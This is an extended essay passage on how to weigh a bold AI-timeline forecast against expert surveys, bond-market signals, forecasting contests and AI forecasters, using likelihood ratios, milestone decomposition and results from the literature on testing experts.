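Yudkowsky's question about who would gain by correcting a mistake gives quite different answers for different groups.

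| Group | How people join | What a mistaken forecast costs them |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers in the 2023 survey | They publish in one of six leading AI venues | Nothing: the payment didn't depend on accuracy |
| Superforecasters | They do very well on earlier forecasting questions | A worse score, once the question resolves |
| Investors in long-term bonds | They have money to invest | Money, possibly years before the technology arrives |

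A researcher who believes the survey date is ten years too late can't profit from the error or correct it, so the figure stands until the next edition. By this test, the survey is closer to the Bank of Japan than to the share price of a large company. But the researchers have no strong incentive to be wrong, and most are probably giving an honest guess about something they have had little reason to study.

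Lewis's argument from averages requires the members' errors to be independent. Suppose a hundred forecasters each miss the true date by about ten years. If their errors are unrelated, the average will typically be only about one year out. But if half of the variance comes from a mistake they all share, such as a popular assumption about computing costs, the average will typically be about seven years out, and adding a million more forecasters will barely improve it. Goldman makes the same point about followers who repeat whatever their leader believes. They would agree with the leader whether or not the leader was right, so their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds no evidence.

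Modesty can itself make people's forecasts less independent of each other. Lewis imagines three peers whose first impressions are 80% for Adam and 40% each for Beatrice and Charlie. Beatrice hears Adam's figure and changes hers to 60%. Charlie then averages his own 40% with their stated figures and gets 60%, although the three first impressions average 53%. He has counted Adam's opinion one and a half times, because Beatrice's revised figure already included it. For the same reason, forecasts from people who have all seen the running average on a website give weaker support than the same number of forecasts made in isolation. Lewis's remedy is for people to report their own impression, meaning the credence they reached before taking other people's opinions into account.

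### When the wording changes the answer

A group can have good members and still give answers that can't all be true. The AI Impacts survey of AI researchers is unusually good for testing this because it includes differently worded questions about similar milestones. The 2023 edition is the newest with published results. AI Impacts ran another in 2024 but still listed its results as "coming soon" in late October 2025.

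The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. These dates can't both be right. Once machines can do every task, they can presumably do every occupation too, since people do their jobs by doing tasks. The date for occupations should therefore be no later, but it was 69 years later. The dates given a 10% chance were only ten years apart. In the 2022 edition, the 50% dates were 104 years apart, so the contradiction has shrunk but is still large.

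*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* explains the later date by treating full automation as also requiring economic deployment. That doesn't fit the question, which asked when all occupations would be fully automatable and told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption. Some may have thought about adoption anyway. Respondents had also just answered questions about particular occupations, including one they expected to be among the last to be automated, and having a specific job in mind, such as surgeon or novelist, makes it easier to doubt that machines will replace every worker.

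AI Impacts randomly assigned each researcher a wording, according to its *FAQ*. No individual had to contradict themselves, but the two groups should have held much the same views, so their answers differed because of the questions. AI Impacts knew from earlier editions that wording mattered, and kept the different versions so that readers could see the effect. A survey that asks one question in one way may look more coherent only because it cannot show how much the wording matters.

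Low participation is less worrying than it looks. About 15% of the roughly 20,000 researchers contacted took part, but the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and about 95% of those who answered any questions finished the survey. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were somewhat less likely to respond and tended to expect capable machines earlier, so their absence probably made the combined date a little too late. These effects are far too small to explain the 69-year gap. AI Impacts itself sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable and recommends treating them as rough estimates.

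The headline date also depends on how analysts combine the answers. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that an analyst then has to fit a curve to each person's answers and merge the curves into one, and that both steps involve judgement.

A published forecast may measure something other than the probability of the event. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that its average expert gave a 23% chance of a "rapid" AI scenario by 2030, but the question had asked what share of the panel would choose that scenario as the closest match to reality. After a reader objected, the institute corrected its report and *Introducing LEAP*, the post that presented the results. The two quantities can differ widely. If every expert were certain that 23% of the panel would pick "rapid"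 and that most would pick a slower scenario, they would all expect the slower scenario to win. So a claimant who gives the rapid scenario a 60% chance can't measure their disagreement with the experts by comparing that number with the 23%.

Incoherent answers make a consensus a less precise baseline. Suppose that rewording the question could move the group's 15% to anything between 5% and 30%. The claimant's 60% then implies odds between 3.5 and 28 times the group's, so the claimant can't know in advance how much evidence the disagreement calls for. It makes sense to ask the group again about something more concrete, such as whether a named system will complete a defined job by a given date, because people have fewer ways to misread such a question. Until then, the claimant shouldn't treat the 15% as precise, but shouldn't discard it either, because a group that gives inconsistent dates may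 still be right that the claimant's date is too early.

### What interest rates suggest about investors' expectations

Bond investors avoid some of these problems, because nobody has to survey them and they lose money if they are wrong. In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue that investors who expected transformative AI soon would push up real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. When they first made this argument, in January 2023, they concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI soon.

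Their reasoning starts from why people save. Someone who expects to be far richer in ten years has little reason to go without today, and someone who expects humanity to be extinct has even less. If fewer people want to save and more want to borrow, borrowers have to offer a higher rate. A standard formula expresses this:

r = ρ + γg + δ

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, γ is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. With impatience of 1%, growth of 2%, γ equal to 1 and no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. If people expected growth of 30% a year, the rate would be 31%. Good and bad outcomes from AI both raise the rate, so the argument doesn't depend on which one investors expect. Chow and colleagues also compared countries and found that long-term real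 rates were higher where people expected faster growth.

Investors are not certain, however, and uncertainty weakens the signal a great deal. Take a bond that pays out in thirty years, and let p be the probability that within ten years AI either sends growth to 30% a year or kills everyone. In the first case the holders will be so rich by the time the bond pays that the money means almost nothing to them, and in the second there will be no holders. Either way the bond is nearly worthless to them with probability p, which raises its yearly rate by about:

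−ln(1 − p) / 30

At p = 60%, the rate rises by about 3 percentage points, from 3% to 6%. At p = 15%, it rises by only half a point, which a change in government borrowing could easily hide. Low long-term rates are therefore decent evidence that investors don't share the claimant's 60%, but they are hardly any evidence of whether investors put the probability at 15% or at zero.

The argument also holds only if the people who set bond prices expect to share in the new wealth. If they expect AI to take their jobs while the gains go to a few owners, they may save more, which pushes rates down. The argument covers only explosive economic growth or extinction, so rates could stay low even if AGI arrived on the claimant's date but took decades to transform the economy. It also depends on investors who see the change coming betting enough money on it. Such a bet can look pointless, since the winnings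 would be worth little if AI made everyone rich and nothing if it killed everyone. Chow and colleagues answer that the investor profits earlier, as soon as other investors reach the same view and rates rise. But the investor has to hold the position until then, perhaps for years, and someone who expects rapid AI progress may prefer to buy shares in chipmakers.

Even Yudkowsky's praise of markets does not extend this far. In footnotes to *Inadequacy and Modesty*, he limits it to the short-term prices of shares relative to one another and notes that economists still debate whether bonds as a whole are sensibly priced against stocks.

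The real yield on thirty-year US government bonds has risen since the argument first appeared, from about 1.5% in January 2023 to around 2.5% during 2025. If AI were the only cause, the formula would imply that investors had raised their probability from zero to about 26%. But the same yield climbed from below zero to 1.5% during 2022, mostly because central banks were fighting inflation, so a one-point rise can happen without AI.

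*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, 2025) tried to isolate AI's effect by looking at US bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. Chow and colleagues would predict the opposite if each release had led investors to expect transformative AI sooner. On the standard model, investors must have lowered their expectations of growth or come to see extreme outcomes as less likely. Bond investors may have found the releases disappointing. Yields may instead have fallen because people who feared for their jobs began to save more, in which case low rates would be compatible with investors expecting powerful AI quite soon.

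## Turning the claim into predictions and scoring them against the consensus

The claimant, who gives the milestone a 60% chance, and the group, which gives it 15%, can test their disagreement early by writing down what each expects to happen before then. Before the first result comes in, they need a definition of the milestone, someone to judge whether it has been met, a probability for each range of dates, some earlier milestones on which their forecasts differ, and a copy of the consensus forecast from the day the claim was made.

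### Rewriting a claim so that it can fail

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. About seven months later he told an interviewer that this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then, when pressed, that it was true of many teams but "not uniformly". Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research examined the claim in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* He concluded that AI wrote about 90% of the merged code (what goes into the company's shared codebase) on a minority of teams, and about half of it across the company. The company-wide figure was probably closer to 90% if one also counted scripts that someone ran once and threw away. Whether the prediction came true therefore depends on what counts as code and whose code is counted.

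A version that could fail would read something like this:

> There is a 65% probability that in September 2025, AI will write at least 90% of the lines that Anthropic merges into its codebase, leaving out teams that generate training data. An auditor whom both sides have named in advance will count the lines.

The 65% is Greenblatt's interpretation of Amodei's words, and the exclusion follows his advice on where the prediction is clearest. This version would have failed on his figures. He estimates he won "a little over 1 bit" from Amodei, where a bit is a factor of two in the likelihood ratio. Amodei's 65% left a 35% chance of a miss, so a rival who won exactly one bit would have put that chance at 70%. Greenblatt said at the time that the prediction wouldn't come true, but he didn't write down a probability, so his side of the score is also a reconstruction.

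The forecast should also give probabilities for several dates. Suppose two people both give a milestone a 60% chance by the end of 2029, but the first gives it 5% by the end of 2027 and the second gives it 50%. If 2027 ends without it, the first should still be at about 58%, while the second should drop to 20%, because most of their 60% was for dates that have now passed. If only the 60% had been recorded, the two forecasts would look the same, and the second person could keep claiming 60%.

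Forecasters change their minds, which is another reason to keep a dated copy. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that helped write the timeline for AI 2027, published in April 2025, has tracked its co-authors' later forecasts. By January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that outperforms the best engineers at AI companies had moved to late 2029, and Eli Lifland's to early 2032. It was reasonable to revise the dates because the evidence had changed, but the April 2025 forecasts are the ones to score.

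Scoring the claim also requires a dated copy of the consensus, with the exact wording and the number of people who answered, because a later figure will already reflect much of the news that the claimant says they foresaw.

### Working back from the final date

Greenblatt's longer analysis, *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (Redwood Research, November 2025), is a good example of turning a distant claim into nearer ones. Anthropic had told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027 that would match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Greenblatt restated this as a system that could do nearly all AI research without human help, nearly all the scientific research that a given company does remotely, and the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do from a computer. He would call the prediction clearly false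 if AI obviously could do none of these by the start of July 2027.

Anthropic's statements ranged from "we expect" to "could", so Greenblatt assumed that the company meant a probability of about 50%. His own figure was 6%. If powerful AI arrives in time, the likelihood ratio will favour Anthropic by 0.50/0.06, or about 8. If it doesn't, the ratio will favour Greenblatt by only 0.94/0.50, or about 1.9.

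He didn't want to wait until 2027 for so little, so he asked what 2026 would have to look like if Anthropic was right. He assumed that progress would be fairly smooth. He then took the AI 2027 scenario, in which comparable systems arrive around September 2027, and squeezed its remaining timeline to about 60% of its length, because Anthropic's date was earlier and real progress was already running behind the scenario. This gave him a series of milestones inside an AI company:

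| Date | What Anthropic's forecast would imply |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | Engineers work as if 1.8 times as fast, and AI usually completes tasks that take them a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times as fast, and tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times as fast, and tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | AI does virtually all AI research |
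| March 2027 | Powerful AI |

Greenblatt expected December 2026 to roughly resemble the March 2026 row. The two forecasts therefore diverge by June 2026, a year before the final deadline.

He also said in advance how much each result would change his forecast, which makes it much harder to explain a result away later. If the June row came true, he would raise his chance of powerful AI by early 2027 from 6% to perhaps 15%, which multiplies the odds by 2.8. If 2026 went as he expected, he would move his own dates slightly later, and he thought Anthropic should then admit its mistake.

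The main weakness is that Anthropic never agreed to this timeline. Greenblatt wrote it on Anthropic's behalf and invited corrections, but a claimant can always disown milestones that someone else wrote. It would be better for claimants to write their own, or at least to agree to the list before the first date on it.

A milestone is useful if the two sides' forecasts for it differ a lot and it bears on the final date. If the claimant gives a 95% chance that next year's model will beat this year's and the consensus gives 90%, a hit has a likelihood ratio of 1.06, which barely favors the claimant. A milestone on which the forecasts differ sharply can still be weak evidence for the claim, because a forecaster who predicts chip sales unusually well may have no special insight into what people will build with the chips.

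Some of the best questions are about the present, because they can be answered without waiting. In its documentation for Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, Anthropic reported a staff survey that put the productivity gain from the model at about 4x. Greenblatt replied in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that his best guess was about 1.55x. If he came to believe that AI was as useful to Anthropic as having everyone work four times as fast, his median date for AI that could take over the company's coding would move from four years away to about 1.3 years away. A careful study of one company's staff could therefore shift his forecast by more than two and a half years.

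But "four times as productive" can mean that AI helps as much as making everyone work four times as fast, that it helps as much as quadrupling the staff, or that last week's work would have taken four times as long without it. Greenblatt thinks that extra staff are worth much less than extra speed, and that much of what people do with AI is work they wouldn't otherwise have done. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), which tries to predict when AI will take over coding, weighs estimates of the current speed-up from 1.04 to 4. Going by the staff survey, the June 2026 milestone of an almost threefold gain was reached two months early, but by Greenblatt's estimate it was far from being reached.

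The measure can also become unreliable before the question resolves. The research group METR measures AI systems by the length of software task they complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a human. Greenblatt suggested halving METR's figure to estimate what AI could do on real tasks inside a company. A two-week task is about 80 working hours, so confirming the June milestone would have required a METR result of 160 hours. In May 2026, a notice on METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. A written definition should therefore name a fallback measure or void the question if the first measure fails.

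### Scoring the 60% and the 15%

Suppose that the claimant and the group have agreed on five milestones, all due within two years, and that for each one the claimant says 60% and the group says 15%. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that one side or the other has the right probability. "The insight is real" then means that such milestones really do have a 60% chance. Each result has a likelihood ratio:

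Hit: 0.60 / 0.15 = 4

Miss: 0.40 / 0.85 ≈ 0.47

A sceptical reader who gives the insight a 10% chance of being real starts at odds of 1/9. One hit multiplies those odds by 4, which raises the probability to about 31%, so the reader should still think the claimant is more likely wrong than right. A miss would instead lower the probability to about 5%.

If the milestones are independent, the ratios multiply. Five hits give 4⁵ = 1,024, which would persuade almost anyone. Three hits and two misses give about 14, and two hits and three misses give about 1.7. A claimant who misses most of their milestones can still gain because two out of five is closer to the 60% forecast than to the 15% forecast. The two forecasts score equally when about 35% of the milestones arrive, so a claimant can beat the consensus while being badly overconfident. If the true rate is 40%, the claimant will eventually win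 by an enormous margin, but anyone who adopts their 60% forecast will be 20 points too high.

Technology milestones are seldom independent. Suppose AI progress will be either fast, giving each milestone a 90% chance, or slow, giving each a 10% chance. The claimant puts the probability of fast progress at 62.5% and the group puts it at 6.25%, so for each milestone taken alone, their forecasts are still 60% and 15%. But five hits now show only that progress is fast, which the claimant thought ten times as likely as the group did, so the likelihood ratio can't exceed 10, even if there were fifty milestones and all of them were hits.

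| Hits out of five | Ratio if independent | Reader moves from 10% to | Ratio with a shared cause | Reader moves from 10% to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,024 | 99% | 10 | 53% |
| 4 | 120 | 93% | 9.8 | 52% |
| 3 | 14 | 61% | 4 | 31% |
| 2 | 1.7 | 16% | 0.47 | 5% |
| 1 | 0.20 | 2% | 0.40 | 4% |
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.3% | 0.40 | 4% |

With the shared cause, two hits out of five count against the claimant, because they make slow progress the likelier explanation.

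Both sides can allow for this by revising their forecasts after each result and scoring the revised figures. In the example, one hit should move the group from 15% to 40% on the next milestone, and the claimant from 60% to 85%. The ratio for a second hit is then 0.85/0.40, or about 2.1, instead of 4. If the group does revise this way, multiplying the ratios gives the right total without anyone modeling the cause.

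The milestones Greenblatt derived are close to the shared-cause case, since nearly all of them depend on how much AI speeds up AI research. A claimant who wants stronger evidence should add predictions from other parts of the argument, for instance about electricity supply, investment or how quickly businesses adopt the technology.

### Why a forecaster should not be tested alone

We need the consensus because a claimant who knows nothing can pass the simpler test of whether their probabilities match what happens, even over thousands of forecasts. The economists Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved this for calibration in 1998. The trick works roughly as follows.

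A hypothetical forecaster knows nothing about the weather and announces only multiples of 10%. So far, it has rained on one more of their 30% days than perfect calibration requires, and on one fewer of their 40% days. Today they toss a coin to choose between 30% and 40%. If it rains, saying 40% would shrink the error on the 40% days by 0.6, while saying 30% would enlarge the error on the 30% days by 0.7. If it stays dry, saying 30% would shrink the error on the 30% days by 0.3, while saying 40% would enlarge the error on the 40% days by 0.4.

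Either way, the total error grows by only 0.05 on average, or about five days in a hundred, and announcing finer percentages makes this increase smaller. When the errors are unequal, the forecaster weights the coin. A suitable pair of neighbouring forecasts always exists, because it can't rain on fewer than 0% of days or on more than 100%. The forecaster ends up close to calibrated whatever the weather does, without having learned anything about it.

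Better tests run into the same trouble. Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2003, and Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni showed more generally in 2009, that an uninformed forecaster can pass any test that reaches a verdict in finite time and is unlikely to fail a true expert. According to Pomatto's *Testable forecasts* (2021), this result requires that the tester be willing to pass a true expert whatever the true probabilities are, with no theory that rules any of them out, and that the forecaster be free to choose forecasts at random. The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and nature. A forecaster who knew the probabilities nature was using to choose outcomes could report them and pass. The minimax theorem from game theory then implies that some random way of forecasting passes however nature chooses.

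Hardly anyone who predicts technology runs such an algorithm, and the theorem doesn't suggest that well-calibrated people are usually frauds. But there are cruder ways to game calibration, and they are easy. A claimant who picks their own questions can add a few dozen safe ones, answer each with 95% confidence, and build a good calibration record that has no bearing on their one bold date.

### How a rival forecast helps

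A likelihood ratio against a good rival is much harder to fake. Suppose that the group's 15% is the right probability. The average ratio the claimant can expect is then:

0.15 × 4 + 0.85 × 0.47 = 1

The average can't exceed 1 for any other forecast the claimant might make, random or not. It follows that if the group's probabilities are right throughout, the claimant has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching a ratio of 20, however many milestones there are and however cunning the strategy. (With many claimants, of course, a few will get there by luck.)

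Al-Najjar and Weinstein's *Comparative Testing of Experts* (2008) shows that comparing two experts can work where every test of a single expert fails. It assumes that one of the two knows the true probabilities. The tester doesn't need to know those probabilities or see any forecasts beyond the ones the experts actually made. Within a fixed time, either the test identifies the informed expert or the two experts' forecasts turn out to have been close, in which case the choice hardly matters.

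The test is guaranteed to be right only with high probability, so it will sometimes name the wrong expert. *On comparison of expert* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2017) shows that a test that never makes this mistake must sometimes give no verdict. That seems a fair trade-off, and a reader scoring the claimant at 60% should be willing to say "too early to tell" while the ratio stays near 1.

The assumption that either the claimant or the consensus is informed matters more with technology dates, because it is quite possible that both are wrong. The comparison then shows only which of them was less wrong.

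Winning by a small margin also proves very little, as Pomatto shows with an example. Five milestones can turn out in 32 different ways. A strategist picks one of these at random, calls it impossible, and spreads its probability over the other 31 in proportion to what the consensus gave them. Unless the excluded outcome happens, the strategist will have given the actual result slightly more probability than the consensus did, and so will "beat the consensus" at least 31 times out of 32 without knowing anything. The test should therefore require a large margin, set in advance. If passing requires giving the actual result at least 10 times the probability the consensus gave it, no strategy can guarantee passing more than a tenth of the time. Such a test will also fail a true expert who agrees with the consensus, but that expert isn't claiming to know better.

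Pomatto's own solution compares the forecaster with a hypothetical observer instead of a human rival. The tester starts with a theory that limits what the true probabilities could be, and rejects any forecast the theory doesn't allow. The observer accepts the theory, starts with no opinion about the details and learns from the results. A forecaster passes if they gave the actual results a higher probability than the observer did.

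Suppose the theory is that rain has the same unknown chance every day. It then rains on 16 days out of 20. An expert who said 80% every day gave that sequence about 4.6 times as much probability as an observer who began by treating every chance from 0% to 100% as equally likely. A charlatan who guessed 50% every day gave it about a tenth as much probability as the observer did, and so fails the test.

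This test works only if the theory is true and the observer's forecasts differ enough from those of every forecaster the theory allows. Someone testing a claim about AI might assume that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles at a constant but unknown interval. A claimant who expects the doubling to speed up would then fail before making any predictions, even though they might be right. The tester's assumptions have to be broad enough to include the claimant's theory, but not so broad that they allow every theory.

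### Contracts that an uninformed expert would refuse

Another approach is to offer people a bet and see who takes it. *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts* (Barreras and Riascos, 2016) describes a contract that pays an expert according to how much better their Brier score is than a rival's, plus a small bonus. The contract can work with a single event.

If the contract pays $1,000 for each point of difference in the Brier score, a claimant at 60% facing a rival at 15% gains $562.50 if the event happens and loses $337.50 if it doesn't. If 60% is the true probability, the claimant expects to gain $202.50. With a $40 bonus, an expert who knows the true probability expects to make at least $40 whatever the rival forecasts.

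Suppose an expert has no idea whether the probability is 15% or 60%, and fears that the rival knows. The expert's safest answer is halfway, at 37.5%. If the rival knows the truth, the expert loses $51 on average with this answer, which is more than the bonus. An expert who judges the offer by its worst case therefore turns it down. Choosing an answer at random doesn't help, because spreading out the guesses increases the average squared error.

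The contract works only if the uninformed expert finds at least two probabilities plausible, thinks the rival may be informed, and cares only about the worst case. The tester also has to set the bonus separately for each pair of experts. If two ignorant people give the same forecast, both collect the bonus. The biggest limitation in practice is that the contract deters only people who know they are uninformed. A claimant who sincerely but wrongly believes the probability is 60% will sign at once, so willingness to bet shows only that the claimant is sincere, and the claim still has to be checked against the results.

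In *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026) study a single expert whose advantage is the ability to find things out. No contract that every expert would accept will deter any charlatan if experts can't learn more after signing. When they can learn more, charlatans may be deterred by a simple contract in which the expert receives a payment, names the outcome they consider least likely, and pays a penalty if it occurs.

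In the paper's example, each of two theories gives a different outcome a 75% chance, and a pilot study would identify the right theory 75% of the time. If the payment is $350 and the penalty $800, a charlatan who thinks the two outcomes equally likely expects to lose $50. An expert who starts with the same opinion can run the study, cut the risk of the penalty from 50% to 37.5%, and expect to gain $50, less the cost of the study. The tester has to know roughly how much the expert could learn and at what cost. Whitmeyer and Zhang also prove that no such contract can deter every charlatan, because one who is sure of the answer, rightly or wrongly, will still sign.

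This fits some technology claims well. An engineer who can run experiments that outsiders can't may predict the arrival date no better than anyone else today, but should be able to predict it better in six months.

### Choosing the baseline

A claimant can look impressive by comparing their forecast with a weak one. Suppose the claimant gave a 60% chance and the survey's estimate was 15%, but a good forecaster using only public information would have said 45% on the same day. One hit has a ratio of 4 against the survey but only 1.3 against the better forecaster, because most of the claimant's apparent insight was already available from public information. Even five independent hits at 1.3 multiply to only about 4.

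AI systems have recently made it cheap to get good forecasts on dozens of milestone questions on a particular day. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench scores AI systems and people on questions that have no answer yet, drawn from prediction platforms and from data series such as economic statistics. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that superforecasters led by 0.017 Brier points, about a year of AI progress, and projected that AI would catch up in November 2026.

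AI caught up sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms, which no AI system had done before.

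The comparison is indirect because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to adjust each score for the difficulty of the questions. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports superforecasters' objections to this. They also say that doing well on many questions depends more on access to data than on judgement, and that with several new systems entering every two weeks, one was bound to do well by chance. Good Judgment has a financial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objections are sensible.

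Metaculus avoids the first of these problems by giving professional forecasters and AI systems the same questions and hiding the professionals' answers. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of the best AI systems scored 20 points per question below the professionals. In spring 2026 it was 1.25 points behind over 99 questions, with a 95% interval from 4.87 behind to 2.37 ahead. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 0.26 points by the summer. The best AI forecasters are therefore now about level with the best people on two quite different methods of comparison. The choice of system still matters, since a team of all 274 AI entrants in the summer scored 12 points below the professionals.

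The baseline should also include a market price, if there is one. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that none of 527 ForecastBench entrants had beaten the current price on questions where they could see it, after allowing for the number of tests. An AI system and a superforecaster who both stay close to the price will score about the same, so some of the parity on those questions may only show that both can tell when to follow a good price.

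Anyone who wants an AI baseline should run it on the day of the claim and save the answer, which takes minutes. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) warns that models can't convincingly simulate ignorance of what has happened since, and cites an experiment that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when models were told to do so. For an old claim with no saved baseline, the next best option is a reconstruction, which should be trusted only if it is done as carefully as in Murphy (2026). That study tested an AI forecaster on 400 past ForecastBench questions, limiting its searches by date and checking for leaks of later information. The forecaster significantly beat a baseline built from crowd forecasts and past frequencies.

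An AI baseline can also help to distinguish private evidence from better reasoning. A claimant who consistently beats a strong AI forecaster that has all the public facts may well have private evidence. A claimant who professes only to reason better can publish the argument, and a tester can run the AI forecaster with and without it. If the argument moves the forecast from 20% to 50%, it is persuasive to a capable reader, but it still has to be checked against the milestones to see whether it is right.

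These systems' record comes mostly from conventional questions that resolve within months. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says the open problem is how far their success extends to other kinds of questions, such as what would happen if some other event came first. Nobody has a comparable record of predicting technology arrival dates a decade ahead. An AI forecast is probably the best baseline for a milestone due next year. For the final date, the claimant's forecast should also be compared with the survey and any market price, all saved on the same day.

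## Allowing for luck, boldness and money made

A claimant who has made three bold predictions, all of them correct, looks like someone who knows something. Suppose instead that they were guessing, and that each prediction independently had a 15% chance of coming true. The chance of getting all three right is 0.15³, or about 1 in 300. But if 100 people each make three such guesses, there is about a 29% chance that at least one of them gets all three right, and among 1,000 people it is about 97%:

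1 − (1 − 0.15³)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.29 and 1 − (1 − 0.15³)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.97

Journalists will interview the lucky guesser and ignore the rest, so readers have to do the counting themselves.

### Counting the other guessers and the misses

Suppose 1,000 people each made three such calls, and ten of them had real insight, meaning that their calls come true 60% of the time. About two of the ten will get all three right, and so will about three of the 990 guessers. Someone with a perfect record therefore has about a 39% chance of having insight. Likelihood-ratio scoring gives the same answer. Each hit is four times as likely from someone with insight as from a guesser, so three hits raise the probability of insight from 1% to 39%.

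A reader who starts at 10% instead, because this claimant seems impressive, will end at 88%. But if the claimant seems impressive only because of those three hits, the reader has counted them twice. The starting probability should be the share of all such claimants, including forgotten ones, who have insight. A forecasting website's archive can help, because it shows everyone who gave a milestone more than 50% when the median was 15%. Without an archive, the reader has to guess how many people made such claims, and should probably guess high, because people rarely advertise their failed predictions.

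A claimant's misses also matter. Someone who makes ten independent guesses, each with a 15% chance of being right, has an 18% chance of at least three hits and could then mention only those. If the consensus gave each of ten predictions a 15% chance and the claimant gave each 60%, three hits and seven misses would count against the claimant, because that result is only about a third as likely under the claimant's probabilities as under the consensus's (a likelihood ratio of 0.33). Vague predictions should also be counted if the claimant would have taken credit for them had they come true.

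All this assumes that the three predictions are independent. If all three depend on fast AI progress, the optimists will all be right or all be wrong together, and even a thousand perfect records won't help identify which optimists reason well.

### Why a correct bold forecast can count against the forecaster

Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that people who weigh all the available information seldom predict extreme outcomes, because such outcomes are very rare. People who overreact to a promising sign predict them much more often, and are sometimes right. Denrell and Fang derived their claim from a formal model of forecasting, and found results consistent with it in two laboratory experiments and in economists' forecasts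 from a *Wall Street Journal* survey.

In an invented example, five of 100 new technologies will become big successes. An impressive demonstration comes before four of the five successes, but also before 19 of the 95 failures, so a technology with an impressive demonstration has a 4 in 23, or 17%, chance of succeeding. A careful forecaster gives these technologies a 17% chance and never predicts a success. A forecaster who overreacts predicts success with complete certainty after every impressive demonstration. A third forecaster has a better test, which four of the five successes and only one of the failures pass, and gives the technologies that pass an 80% chance.

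| Forecaster | Successes announced, out of 5 | False alarms | Average Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Overreacts | 4 | 19 | 0.20 |
| Has the better test | 4 | 1 | 0.02 |

Someone who waits for a success and then looks for the people who predicted it will never find the careful forecaster, who scores far better than the overreactor. Any one overreactor is as likely to turn up as any one well-informed forecaster, so if there are ten overreactors for every well-informed forecaster, ten out of eleven people who announced a given success were overreacting.

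A correct bold forecast is therefore a bad sign when overreaction is common and good private evidence is rare. Both may well be true of technology forecasting, since people tend to read too much into weak evidence, and most early signs of a distant technology are weak. But a correct bold forecast is a good sign if the forecaster's other bold forecasts also tend to come true. If the events they give a 60% chance happen 60% of the time, they aren't overreacting, however far they are from the consensus.

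*"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (Denrell, 2013) discusses *Wall Street Journal* data on experts' quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation. It reports that the forecasters closest to conventional wisdom were the most accurate overall. Those who had made one or two spectacular contrarian predictions gained a reputation as sages, although they were wrong more often than not. A contributor to the investing site Daily Speculations objected that the data covered only mid-2002 to mid-2005, and that the study used a measure of accuracy the contributor had never seen in years of work on forecasting.

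The short period is a weakness, because three years of interest rates and inflation contain few separate surprises. It is also unclear how far the result applies to technology. If the whole group is biased in one direction, as superforecasters were on AI benchmarks, a bold forecaster biased in the other direction can outperform the group for years.

### Why a tournament's best forecaster may not win it

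The winner of a forecasting tournament may not be one of its best forecasters, even though winning depends on many questions rather than one spectacular prediction. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated a tournament with 300 contestants and 100 yes-or-no questions, scored by squared error. Each contestant's forecasts were randomly too high or too low, and the typical error ranged from zero for the best contestant to 30 percentage points for the worst. In the simulation, the winner was most often around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the very best contestants never won.

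Aldous explains this with a case where every question is a coin toss. A perfect forecaster says 50% each time and scores exactly 25 points, where lower is better. A contestant who says 40% or 60% at random scores 26 on average, but luck typically moves that score by about a point, so this contestant beats the perfect forecaster around 15% of the time. Among hundreds of inaccurate contestants, a few will happen to err mostly in the direction of what occurred, and Aldous expects a winning score of about 23. The best forecasters can't reach it because they all give nearly the same answers and get nearly the same score.

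Skill is easier to see in a comparison between two people. In the simulation, a contestant with a typical error of 10 points beat one with a typical error of 15 points 78% of the time. So it is better to choose the claimant and the rival before the questions resolve than to check afterwards who came top.

The paradox weakens when even the best contestants make large errors. With typical errors of 15 to 45 points, better forecasters won more often than worse ones, though the winners were still less concentrated among the best forecasters than one might guess. Technology forecasting is probably closer to this case, since hardly anyone can get within a few points of the true probability. Aldous considers it a serious limitation that the contestants in his model erred independently, because real contestants read the same news and tend to err in the same direction. He also cites evidence that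 superforecasters stayed accurate for two years in a row across hundreds of questions, which luck alone can't easily explain. Anyone judging a claimant who has won one tournament should ask how they did in the next.

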